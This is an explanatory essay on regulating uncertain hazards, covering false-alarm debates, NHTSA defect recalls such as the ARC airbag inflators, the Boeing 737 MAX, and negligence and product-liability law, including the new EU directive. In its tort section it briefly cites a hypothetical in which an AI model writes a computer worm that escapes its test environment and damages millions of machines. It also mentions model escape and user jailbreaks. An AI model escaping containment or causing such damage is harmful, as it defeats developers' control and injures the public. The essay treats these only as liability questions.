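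Swine flu was the most expensive of the false alarms. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. It resembled the strain behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country against an epidemic that never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that was at least five times as common among the vaccinated. By then they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

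The 1976 US swine flu vaccination programme responded to a false alarm, but that does not make it a bad decision. The 1957 pandemic had cost the US about $7 billion. If the programme could have prevented half of a similar loss, it would have been worth its $135 million cost at any probability of a pandemic above about 4%, ignoring the vaccine's side effects. Officials had reason to think the probability was higher, since every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. A better criticism is that they did not properly consider a cheaper option. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, which would have kept most of the protection if the vaccine could have been distributed quickly enough. The head of the disease control agency thought it could not, and the advisory committee never openly discussed the idea.

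Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards is stronger than their evidence supports. They started from a list of alleged false alarms, so the share that really were false alarms shows how often the critics who alleged them were right. Measuring how often precautionary regulation is wrong would require a list of precautionary measures. Critics also tend to notice famous scares, so their allegations probably miss cases such as a small firm dropping a harmless product because of a needless rule.

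The definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because it requires strong evidence of harmlessness. Hansen and Tickner themselves note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. If all 32 disputed cases proved harmless, and governments had regulated all of them, there would be 36 false alarms and 28 real risks. If all 32 proved dangerous, there would be 4 false alarms and 60 real risks. The review's evidence is not enough to determine where the true count falls between these extremes.

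Hansen and Tickner classify acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged some sensitive high-altitude forests in the eastern US, although a government programme found that most forests were not known to be affected. That is a fair reading of their definition, but a regulation can be far too strict for a real risk, and their count of false alarms leaves out such cases.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) makes a more basic criticism of an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). He says the earlier version labels risks as real when nobody has demonstrated harm, for instance by treating a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, or a statistical association as a known cause. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but remain confident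 that genuine false alarms are rare.

### When the precaution did the damage

Some numbers support Sunstein's point that restrictions carry risks of their own. After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan's other nuclear plants also stopped operating. Power companies burned more fossil fuel instead, and electricity became more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated how many people died as a result.

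Neidell and colleagues relied on regional differences in electricity prices, which rose most, by up to 38%, in regions that had depended heavily on nuclear power. They first estimated how much less electricity people used when the price went up, and then how much mortality rose in very cold weather, when people need heating most. They estimated about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which have 28% of the population. If the effect was the same elsewhere, the national figure would be around 4,500. They later published the study in a journal as *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021).

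Neidell and colleagues compare their estimate with the accident's death toll, citing 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected total of about 130 from radiation. They conclude that ending nuclear production probably killed more people than the accident did. This is the wrong comparison for judging the shutdown, because closing the other reactors could only prevent further accidents, and nobody knows how many, if any, it prevented.

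Even so, the estimate weakens the case for the shutdown. On the national figure, the shutdown caused more deaths than it would have prevented even if it had been certain to avert a second accident as deadly as the first. Judged by lives alone, it made sense only if officials feared something considerably worse, such as an accident that contaminated a large city. (People near Fukushima also lost their homes and land, which a count of deaths leaves out.) The government might also have prevented some of the deaths by subsidising winter heating, so part of the toll is due to how it handled the shutdown.

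Drug approval offers more evidence, because regulators have made the same kind of decision many times. The modern American system owes much to thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve it because the maker's safety data were inadequate. In 1962 Congress responded by requiring makers to prove that new drugs worked, not only that they were safe.

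Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year then fell by more than half, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Some of the fall had other causes, because new drugs were becoming rarer in Britain too.

Critics also pointed to individual drugs that were available in Europe but not in the United States. One was practolol, a heart drug that the pharmacologist William Wardell thought could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol later turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Both sides can cite the case, because the American delay kept the drug from heart patients it might have saved but spared others a serious injury.

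A better test comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and spend the money on more reviewers. This made reviews faster without formally lowering the standard of evidence. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons took away at most 56,000. The paper did not measure the gain in patients. It estimated the economic value of earlier access and converted the money into years of life, so the result depends on how well drug sales reflect what a drug does for health. The study is good evidence that slow reviews harm patients, but it does not show that requiring approval is a mistake.

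### What goes missing from the count

False alarms, missed hazards and correct decisions leave very different traces:

| | The hazard was real | The hazard was not real |
|---|---|---|
| The government acted | Harm averted: there are no victims to count | False alarm: the lost benefits are hard to see, and research may stop |
| The government did not act | Missed hazard: there are victims, and often lawsuits and inquiries | Nothing happens, and people forget the warning |

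Missed hazards are much easier to document than the harms of excessive caution. A patient with mesothelioma has a diagnosis and perhaps a former employer to sue. The family of someone who died while the FDA was reviewing a useful drug may never learn that the drug existed. If no company develops a drug because approval would cost too much, the people it would have helped are even harder to identify. A ban can also prevent researchers from learning that it was unnecessary, because the product then has no long-term users to study.

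The bias also works against successful precautions. When a government acts and no disaster follows, critics can say there was no danger. Some of the writers Hansen and Tickner drew on had listed damage to the ozone layer as a false alarm. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of CFCs, the chemicals responsible, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that this avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Avoided cases can only be modelled. The model is credible here because chemists understand what CFCs do to ozone and doctors understand what ultraviolet light does to skin, but few hazards are understood so well.

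Thalidomide is unusual because the averted harm can be seen without a model, by comparing West Germany, which allowed the drug, with the US, which did not. If every country had refused it, Kelsey's decision might now be cited as a case of American regulators keeping a useful medicine from patients.

Even an unbiased count of past cases would not settle how cautious regulators should be. The economist Talbot Page argued in 1978, in work that the US National Academies discuss, that a regulator needs to know both how likely each kind of error is and how much harm it would do. If a missed hazard does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, a policy that raises fifty false alarms for each hazard it catches is still worth having, but if the two are equally harmful, the same policy does fifty times as much harm as it prevents.

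### A technology with no past catastrophe

Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner considered settled, 28 involved a real risk and four were false alarms. That rate does not apply to a technology that has never caused a catastrophe, because most of the cases concern chemicals, food and medicines, for which toxicologists had animal tests or sick people to study. A different selection of past alarms would give a different rate, and the record does not show which selection a new technology belongs to.

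The technology's own clean record doesn't help much either. If the chance of catastrophe is the same every year, four years without one are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual chance as high as 53%. Ruling out an annual chance of 0.4%, the threshold in the earlier example of a $2 billion restriction, would take about 750 years without a catastrophe. Observing many separate installations shortens the wait, but only if they fail independently and all resemble the one whose risk is in question.

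Engineers can sometimes do better by working out how a system might fail. The Rasmussen report, an American study of reactor safety, did this in 1975, before the country had had a major accident at a commercial nuclear plant. According to Hansen and Tickner, it put the chance of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island at between one in 250 and one in 25,000 per reactor per year. With 70 reactors, about the number then operating in the US, that means between one accident every three and a half years and one every 350. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, which fits the higher estimate of the chance better than the lower, though a single accident cannot settle which is right. Even with detailed plans of the reactors and data on how often valves and pumps failed, the engineers' highest estimate was a hundred times their lowest.

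In past cases, early evidence of danger often came from a less serious harm than the one that later made the product notorious. Doctors reported nerve damage in adults taking thalidomide before anyone connected the drug with birth defects, and Kelsey asked the maker about those reports while she was holding up its application. Asbestosis led to regulations decades before most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. A regulator can investigate such signs without knowing the probability of the worst outcome, if someone is recording them and the harm does not take 40 years to appear.

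## How does a recall work when a defect is only suspected?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal agency for vehicle safety, keeps a running record of small warning signs, including drivers' complaints and manufacturers' reports of deaths and injuries. The agency can order a recall but almost never does, because manufacturers usually start one themselves. They carried out nearly 800 vehicle recalls in 2023, most of which were not prompted by an investigation, according to an NHTSA notice in the Federal Register (2024). The formal procedure for ordering a recall matters when a manufacturer denies that there is a defect.

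### From a complaint to a court

An archived NHTSA page explains that no fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation. Staff look at how severe the hazard is, how likely it seems and how many vehicles might have it. In November 2026 the agency opened an investigation of more than 1.2 million Ford Explorers based on eight owner complaints and four injury reports, all about burns from side airbags, according to Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026).

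NHTSA starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which it asks the manufacturer for its data. It then closes the case, secures a recall or moves to an engineering analysis, in which it tests parts, inspects vehicles and asks other manufacturers about similar products. The agency aims to finish the first stage in four months and the second in twelve, according to its training slides. If the evidence still points to a defect, a panel of the agency's experts reviews it and the head of the defects office sends the manufacturer a letter requesting a recall.

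The company can refuse. NHTSA then has to publish an initial decision with its evidence and hear from the manufacturer and the public. Only after that can the agency's head make a final decision and order the recall. If the company still won't comply, the government can sue, but it must prove the defect to a judge who decides the question from scratch. The government lost a long case of this kind in 1988, over the brakes of General Motors' X-cars. Until there is a recall, the company has no duty to tell owners about the suspected defect or to repair it.

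### How many failures make a defect?

The Safety Act, the federal law behind these recalls, defines "defect" in a largely circular way, as including "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". A defect is related to safety if it poses an unreasonable risk of an accident, or of death or injury in one.

The leading interpretation of "defect" comes from *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about pickup truck wheels that broke. General Motors blamed owners for overloading the trucks. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that a type of part is defective if a significant number fail in normal operation, including failures caused by misuse that the maker could have foreseen. A significant number is one that is more than trivial, and it varies with factors such as how much safety depends on the part and how often similar parts fail. Parts that wear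 out with age do not count. The court also allowed the government to prove a defect from the part's failure record alone, without an engineering explanation.

In 1977 the same court decided two more cases against General Motors, one about engine fires and the other about broken steering parts. It held that when a failure is as dangerous as an engine fire, the risk can be unreasonable even if the expected number of injuries is "exceedingly small". It added that the agency need not wait for injuries to occur, because the purpose of the law is to prevent them.

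Under this precautionary rule, a regulator can act before anyone has died and before engineers understand the cause of a fault, but it normally needs evidence of some failures, on the road or in tests. A part that has never failed is much harder to recall, no matter how worrying the theoretical risk is.

### Seven ruptures among 51 million inflators

ARC Automotive, a Tennessee company, made airbag inflators, the metal canisters that fill an airbag with gas in a crash. The gas leaves the canister through a single opening. ARC joined the canister's parts by spinning one against another until the metal melted, which can leave debris inside. If debris blocks the opening, the pressure can burst the canister and throw pieces of metal at the driver.

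NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in July 2015 after two airbag inflator ruptures, and upgraded it the next year after an inflator killed a driver in Canada. In April 2023 it asked ARC to recall 67 million inflators, according to TRT World's *More than 30 million US drivers at risk from dangerous airbag blast*. ARC refused. NHTSA's initial decision that September covered 52 million inflators, Fortune (2023) reported, and in August 2024 the agency revised the total to about 51 million, in 49 million vehicles.

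By then seven of them had ruptured on American roads, killing one person and injuring at least seven. The two sides disagreed about what to compare the seven with:

| Seven ruptures compared with | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All the inflators | 51 million | 1 in 7.3 million |
| Inflators that had deployed in a crash | 1.35 million | 1 in 193,000 |

NHTSA used the second rate, because an inflator that has never gone off has had no chance to rupture. That rate is the right one for someone whose airbag is about to deploy, but the first is closer to the risk an average owner has faced so far, since most airbags never deploy. Both rates are imprecise because they rest on only seven ruptures. The number of deployments is also uncertain. NHTSA had earlier estimated 2.6 million, which would roughly halve the second rate. Even if 1.35 million is exact, the 95% confidence interval for that rate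 runs from about one in 480,000 to one in 94,000.

Manufacturers also pointed to a test in which they set off 918 inflators from scrapyards and none ruptured. At NHTSA's rate, a test that size had only about a 0.5% chance of producing even one rupture, so the result is almost no evidence that the inflators were safe.

ARC and NHTSA disagreed mainly about the cause. ARC called the ruptures "random 'one-off' manufacturing anomalies", which carmakers had dealt with by recalling the affected production lots. It said that nobody had found a root cause, and also that NHTSA had no authority to order a parts supplier to carry out a recall. NHTSA replied that inflators outside the recalled lots kept rupturing, and that the ruptured inflators came from different factories and years but had all gone through the same welding process. Another 23 had ruptured in similar ways in factory tests. ARC itself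 had reproduced four ruptures in 50 attempts in 2016, and in a 2020 patent application it called an existing way of making two welds at once "problematic".

This is good evidence of a welding problem, but weaker evidence that the problem affects all 51 million inflators. In one of the seven ruptures, a weld seems to have failed without any blockage, and NHTSA treated this as another result of the same process. When a regulator describes a cause more broadly, more products share it. NHTSA answered that years of analysis had found no way to tell which inflators were safer, and that 51 million was therefore the narrowest group the evidence supported.

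Suppose, for illustration, that replacing an inflator costs $100 and that a million more would deploy before their cars are scrapped. The recall would cost $5.1 billion and prevent about five ruptures, or roughly $1 billion for each. American transport officials value a prevented death at more than $13 million, so by the break-even rule the recall would be very poor value even if every rupture were fatal. It would be better value if the inflators were becoming more dangerous with age, as those made by Takata did when moisture damaged their propellant. But ARC's inflators are sealed, and a study of 329 of them for General Motors found that moisture was not a concern.

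Some companies argued that NHTSA should weigh the cost. NHTSA answered that the 1975 ruling mentioned cost in connection with parts that wear out, whereas an inflator should never rupture. That is a reasonable reading of the law, but it does not show that the recall is a good use of $5 billion.

In December 2024 NHTSA said it needed to investigate further and would send more requests for information (Fortune, 2024). It does not appear to have announced a final decision since. Most of the inflators are presumably still in cars more than eleven years after the investigation began.

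NHTSA moved much faster in 2026 against inflators marked DTN60DB, which repair shops had fitted to cars after earlier crashes. It issued its initial decision on 2 April and its final decision 27 days later. Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades* describes how unusual the order was. The evidence was far stronger than in the ARC case. NHTSA's *Final Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators* lists twelve ruptures and ten deaths, and every such inflator known to have been in a crash had ruptured. No large carmaker opposed the order. The Chinese company whose initials appear on the inflators suggested they were counterfeit, but NHTSA considered this irrelevant to whether they were dangerous.

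Even so, the agency received its first report in June 2023 but did not open a formal investigation until October 2025. The order made selling the inflators illegal and told their importers to recall them, but nobody knows who the importers are or how many inflators they brought in. An eleventh driver died in August 2026, according to Rambler Texas Media's *Air bag inflator kills 11th person* (2026).

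### What other product laws demand

Much of the delay in the ARC case arose because the agency had to build a case against an unwilling company. A carmaker must report a safety defect within five working days of deciding that it has one, which gives it some reason to put off deciding. Other laws are designed to bring suspected defects to light earlier. A company selling ordinary consumer goods in the US must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that *reasonably supports* the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect. If it is unsure, it can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days.

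Companies sometimes delay reporting anyway. Peloton, which makes exercise equipment, had received more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects being pulled under its Tread+ treadmill by the time it told the Consumer Product Safety Commission about the problem in March 2021. One child had died. In 2023 Peloton agreed to pay a $19 million penalty, partly for reporting late.

The FDA sorts recalls of drugs and medical devices by how likely and how serious the harm is:

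| Class | Likely effect of using the product |
|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm |
| III | Harm is unlikely |

The agency usually assigns the class after the company has begun the recall, so the classes mainly affect how urgently everyone responds. It can order a device recall if it finds a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. It can't order recalls of most drugs, but it can request them, seize stock or go to court.

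The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers most consumer products that have no special safety law. Companies may sell only safe products, meaning those that carry no risk, or only minimal and acceptable risks, in normal or foreseeable use. A manufacturer with reason to believe that its product is dangerous must act immediately, withdrawing or recalling it if necessary.

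The regulation also requires authorities to take due account of the precautionary principle. This gives them a stronger legal basis than NHTSA has for acting on incomplete evidence, but they must still assess the risk and choose a proportionate measure. The same regulation bars companies from calling a recall "precautionary" or "voluntary" in notices to customers, because people who read those words take the danger less seriously.

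### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator accepts a known risk while the maker prepares a fix. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft's new flight-control program, MCAS, relied on a single sensor. That sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

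The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, ordered airlines to add emergency instructions to the flight manual while Boeing rewrote the software. In December, FAA engineers estimated that the fault, if uncorrected, would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years, even if 99 out of 100 crews responded correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. The public learned of the estimate a year later, at a congressional hearing.

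Scaling the estimate to the short term makes the decision easier to understand, though not necessarily to defend. The estimate assumed a fleet that would grow to about 4,800 aircraft, but fewer than 400 were then in service. If the risk is proportional to the number of aircraft, the estimate implies only about a 1% chance of another crash in the following five months. An official who trusted that figure could reasonably have thought there was time to finish the software.

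The aircraft had crashed once in 17 months of service, and at that rate the chance of another crash within five months was about 25%, much higher than the FAA's estimate. One crash is a very poor basis for a rate, but the FAA's estimate depended on assumptions about how often sensors would fail and how well pilots would cope, and the first crash had cast doubt on both. Grounding the aircraft for a few months would also have been reversible, and would have given investigators time to check those assumptions.

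On 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first accident, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed and killed 157 people. The next day, China became the first country to ground the model. Its regulator cited the similarities between the accidents, since both planes were nearly new and had crashed soon after take-off. The European Union followed on 12 March, while the FAA, which wanted data connecting the accidents, still maintained that it had no basis for a grounding order. The FAA issued one on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage had strengthened the link between the crashes. The model did not return to service in the US until late 2020.

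### Recalling software

Carmakers can now fix some recalled cars with a remote software update instead of a visit to a garage. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the US, because its Autosteer feature did not do enough to keep drivers paying attention. Autosteer keeps a car in its lane, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA had begun investigating in August 2021, after Teslas using driver assistance hit emergency vehicles parked at the roadside.

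The steering software could count as defective without malfunctioning, because drivers foreseeably relied on it too much and the 1975 ruling about overloaded trucks had already made manufacturers responsible for foreseeable misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent the cars an update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall worked. Updated cars were still crashing, and drivers could switch off part of the fix.

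Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a similar experience after its cars were found to be passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. It finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, more than three weeks before it filed the recall. But according to Anews, most of the incidents in NHTSA's investigation happened after the update. In November 2026 the agency opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles.

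A software update can reach a whole fleet of cars in days without solving the problem. The same could happen with an AI model that runs on its developer's servers. Engineers can inspect a replacement airbag inflator and test it until it bursts, but driving software can pass every test its makers think of and still fail at a junction with an unusual layout. To be 95% confident that a car illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, regulators would need to see about 3,000 encounters without a failure, and those encounters would have to resemble the ones the car will meet later. A further update could change the software's behaviour and make some of that evidence obsolete.

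### How long investigations take, and how many products get repaired

NHTSA's targets add up to 16 months for the two stages of an investigation. Four cases give an idea of the range, though they are too few to produce an average:

| Investigation | Opened | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC inflators | July 2015 | Recall request, April 2023 | 7 years 9 months |
| Tesla Autosteer | August 2021 | Recall, December 2023 | 2 years 4 months |
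| DTN60DB inflators | October 2025 | Recall order, April 2026 | 6 months |
| Side airbags deploying without a crash | October 2025 | First stage closed, June 2026 | 8 months |

The last case comes from NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), which lists 39 complaints. The preliminary stage of that case alone took twice as long as the target. The times also exclude the period before an investigation opens, which was more than two years for the DTN60DB inflators.

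Once a recall begins, manufacturers report regularly on how many vehicles they have repaired. In an ordinary American car recall, they have usually repaired between 60% and 75% after a year and a half. Improving on that can be hard, as it was in the largest car recall in history, which covered Takata's inflators. By November 2017 the inflators had been linked to at least 18 deaths worldwide, and repairs were free, but mechanics had replaced only 24.6 million of the 43.1 million then under recall in the US, or 57%, according to TRT World's *US agency rejects Ford's petition to delay recall of 3M vehicles*.

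In the break-even formula, the share of inflators replaced limits e, the part of the loss that a measure prevents. If the unrepaired inflators were as dangerous as the others, the recall could prevent only 57% of the future harm, even if every replacement part worked perfectly. The unrepaired inflators may have been more dangerous, because owners of old cars are harder to trace and Takata's inflators deteriorated with age.

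Recalls work far less well for household products. In 2017 the Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that companies corrected about 65% of recalled products, including unsold stock, but only 6% of those already in consumers' hands. The 6% figure probably makes the remaining danger look greater than it is, because many people throw away a cheap product without telling the company.

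## Who pays when a product's danger was unknown?

A recall reaches only the products that someone can find, and the rest may go on injuring people. An injured person can sue, claiming that the defendant was careless, that the activity was so dangerous that the defendant is liable even if careful, or that the product was defective. What the defendant could have known about the danger matters in all three claims, though not equally.

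### Negligence and the Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore since the day before. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault. He reduced the question to the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was negligent if

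B < P × L

Hand gave no figures, but suppose an attendant costs $200 a day, an unattended barge has a 1% chance a day of breaking loose, and the loss would be $50,000. P × L is then $500 a day, more than the attendant costs, so the owner should pay for one. This is the break-even rule for governments, except that a court applies it to a firm after the accident. Here too, only the loss that the precaution would prevent should count, so an attendant who could save the barge only a quarter of the time would be worth $125 a day, less than the cost.

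Courts rarely have a figure for P, the probability of harm, and judges usually tell jurors to ask what a reasonable person would have done. A claim can still succeed when P is unknown, because jurors need only decide whether it was above the break-even threshold. The threshold would be 0.8% a day if an attendant could save the barge half the time.

A firm can't escape liability by remaining ignorant. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an early asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and required them to keep up with research and test their products. As with any other precaution, the cost of a test can be weighed against the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a firm thinks its product has a 1% chance of containing a hidden fault that would do $2 billion of harm, and a $5 million test would find the fault half the time. If the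 firm could then fix the fault cheaply, the test would prevent an expected $10 million of harm, so a reasonable firm would run it.

Following industry practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm. The crews could have heard the forecast if they had carried working radios, but few tugs did at the time. Hand thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution.

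A firm that takes less care than its competitors is more likely to be held liable. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that American courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. In one of its examples, a company's researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. The company could be liable under existing law if it had not taken reasonable care to contain the worm.

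For a negligence claim to succeed, the harm must also have been foreseeable. Van der Merwe and his co-authors think that warnings from AI experts, and from the companies themselves, make it easier to show that misuse was foreseeable. They add that courts can interpret foreseeability broadly or narrowly, and that some have protected gun makers from liability for misuse that anyone could have predicted. If no reasonable firm would have foreseen the harm, negligence law leaves the victim to bear the loss.

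### Activities too dangerous for care to matter

In the 1860s an English mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, who failed to seal old mine shafts underneath it. Water burst through the shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held the mill owner liable although he had not been careless himself. American courts developed a similar rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. To decide whether an activity falls under the rule, they consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care could remove it, how common the activity is and how valuable it is.

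Strict liability can help victims of uncertain hazards because they do not have to prove carelessness, but a court has to know that an activity is dangerous before it can call it abnormally dangerous. The House of Lords faced this difficulty in *Cambridge Water v. Eastern Counties Leather* (1994). A tannery had spilled small amounts of solvent over many years, and the solvent had seeped through the ground into a drinking-water borehole more than a mile away. Nobody could reasonably have foreseen this when the spills occurred. The judges held that even strict liability under *Rylands v. Fletcher* requires the type of damage to be foreseeable, so the water company bore the cost.

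Van der Merwe and colleagues write that frontier AI development could conceivably qualify as abnormally dangerous, since few firms do it and the harm could be unusually large. They note, however, that courts are reluctant to add to the list of such activities and usually refuse to apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. Unless legislators impose strict liability by statute, as some have proposed, the rule would therefore fit a model that escaped from a laboratory better than one whose developer had published its parameters.

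### What counts as a defect

In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a home power tool threw a piece of wood at its user's head. The California Supreme Court held the manufacturer strictly liable for the defective tool, and most other states soon adopted the rule. American law now recognises defects in manufacture, design and warning.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The maker must pay for the injury even if its quality control was excellent. A design defect affects every unit. To prove one, the injured person usually must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost, a test close to the Hand formula. Some states ask instead whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about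 a foreseeable risk.

Strict product liability is fully strict mainly for manufacturing defects. A harmful tendency that an AI model acquires in training will be present in every copy, so it looks more like a design defect. Liability would then depend heavily on what the developer could have foreseen.

### Two New Jersey cases

The New Jersey Supreme Court gave two different answers, two years apart, on whether a manufacturer should pay for harm from a danger that nobody could have discovered.

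*Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982) concerned workers who had fallen ill after handling asbestos insulation. The manufacturers argued that they could not have warned of the danger to such workers because nobody knew of it when they sold the insulation. The court ruled that this was no defence, even if true. It reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, that liability would encourage them to invest in safety research, and that juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have known decades earlier.

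In *Feldman v. Lederle* (1984), a woman's teeth had turned grey because she took the antibiotic Declomycin as a small child in the early 1960s. The maker said that the side effect was unknown when she first took it. This time the court made the duty to warn depend on what the maker knew or should have known, and confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances. But it also shifted the burden of proof to the maker, which had to show that the information had not been reasonably available. The court's reason was that the maker was in a better position than the patient to know what research existed.

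Most American courts now take an approach closer to *Feldman*, at least in requiring that the danger was knowable. The usual argument for this approach is that a firm cannot guard against a danger it has no means of discovering, and insurers cannot set a premium for one. The best argument for *Beshada* is that what is knowable depends partly on how much research firms do. Suppose $30 million of research would have a 5% chance of revealing a danger in time to prevent $1 billion of harm. The research would be worth $50 million to society. A firm that must pay for the harm in any case has a reason to do the research. Under *Feldman*, a firm may do better by skipping the research if it expects a court to decide later that the danger was undiscoverable. In theory a court could find the firm negligent for this, but it would have to work out years later what the research would have shown.

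That incentive is weak when harm takes decades to appear. A firm that discounts future costs at 7% a year would treat a $1 billion bill due in 40 years as costing about $67 million today. The firm may also be unable to pay by the time the bill is due. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, the month after it lost *Beshada*.

Asbestos was also an odd product to use for a rule about unknowable danger, because British inspectors had documented asbestosis in 1930. The New Jersey court assumed that the danger was undiscoverable only to decide whether the defence would work if the manufacturers proved it was.

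### The European defence

EU law has included a development-risk defence since 1985. This lets a producer escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect when it supplied the product.

In *Commission v. United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice held that the standard refers to the most advanced accessible knowledge anywhere, not to what firms in the industry usually know. The court's adviser gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal, which a European producer might reasonably have no access to.

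An English case from 2001, *A v. National Blood Authority*, made the defence narrower still. More than a hundred people had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood authorities knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no way to tell which bags. The judge rejected the defence because the danger was known, even though nobody could find it in a particular bag. By the same reasoning, an AI developer who knows that users find jailbreaks could not rely on the defence just because nobody had yet discovered the one that an attacker used. (The ruling does not bind courts in the EU, which might be more lenient.)

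Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new product liability law, keeps the defence but narrows it for manufacturers that still control a product after sale, for example by supplying software updates. They must show that the defect remained undiscoverable during that period too. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could therefore become liable for a defect that researchers discover a year after release.

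Member states can still exclude or limit the defence. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national legislation by the law firm Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

The various rules differ most when the evidence about past knowledge is unclear:

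| Rule | Who pays if nobody could have known? | Who pays if it is unclear whether anyone could have known? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The injured person | Usually the injured person |
| *Beshada* | The maker | The maker |
| *Feldman* | The injured person | The maker |
| EU law with the development-risk defence | The injured person | The maker |
| EU law without the defence, as in Finland | The maker | The maker |

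For an uncertain hazard, the last column probably matters more than the middle one, because few dangers are truly undiscoverable and people often argue about what a firm could have discovered.

### What else the new directive changes

The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes on a disc, as a download or over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is debatable how far this exemption protects a company that gives away an open-weight model to attract customers to its other services.

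A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges can consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. Victims can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. They can also claim for psychological harm, as Inside Privacy notes, but not for purely financial losses such as a lost business opportunity.

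The changes to the rules of proof may matter most. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, and according to Reed Smith this may mean compiling it specially. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

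A court will also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a product's complexity makes the defect or the cause excessively difficult to prove, the victim has to show only that it is likely. Under these presumptions, which the manufacturer can rebut, someone harmed by an opaque AI system may not have to explain how it failed, but still needs some evidence that it did.

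For illnesses that are slow to appear, the directive also extends the time limit from the usual ten years after the product went on the market to 25. That would still exclude many cases of mesothelioma, which takes about 40 years to develop.

These rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected from 9 December. Member states still have until 9 December to change their own laws, and several will probably miss that deadline. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven that had taken only initial steps and five with no known public progress, including Spain. Until a country passes its law, victims there generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

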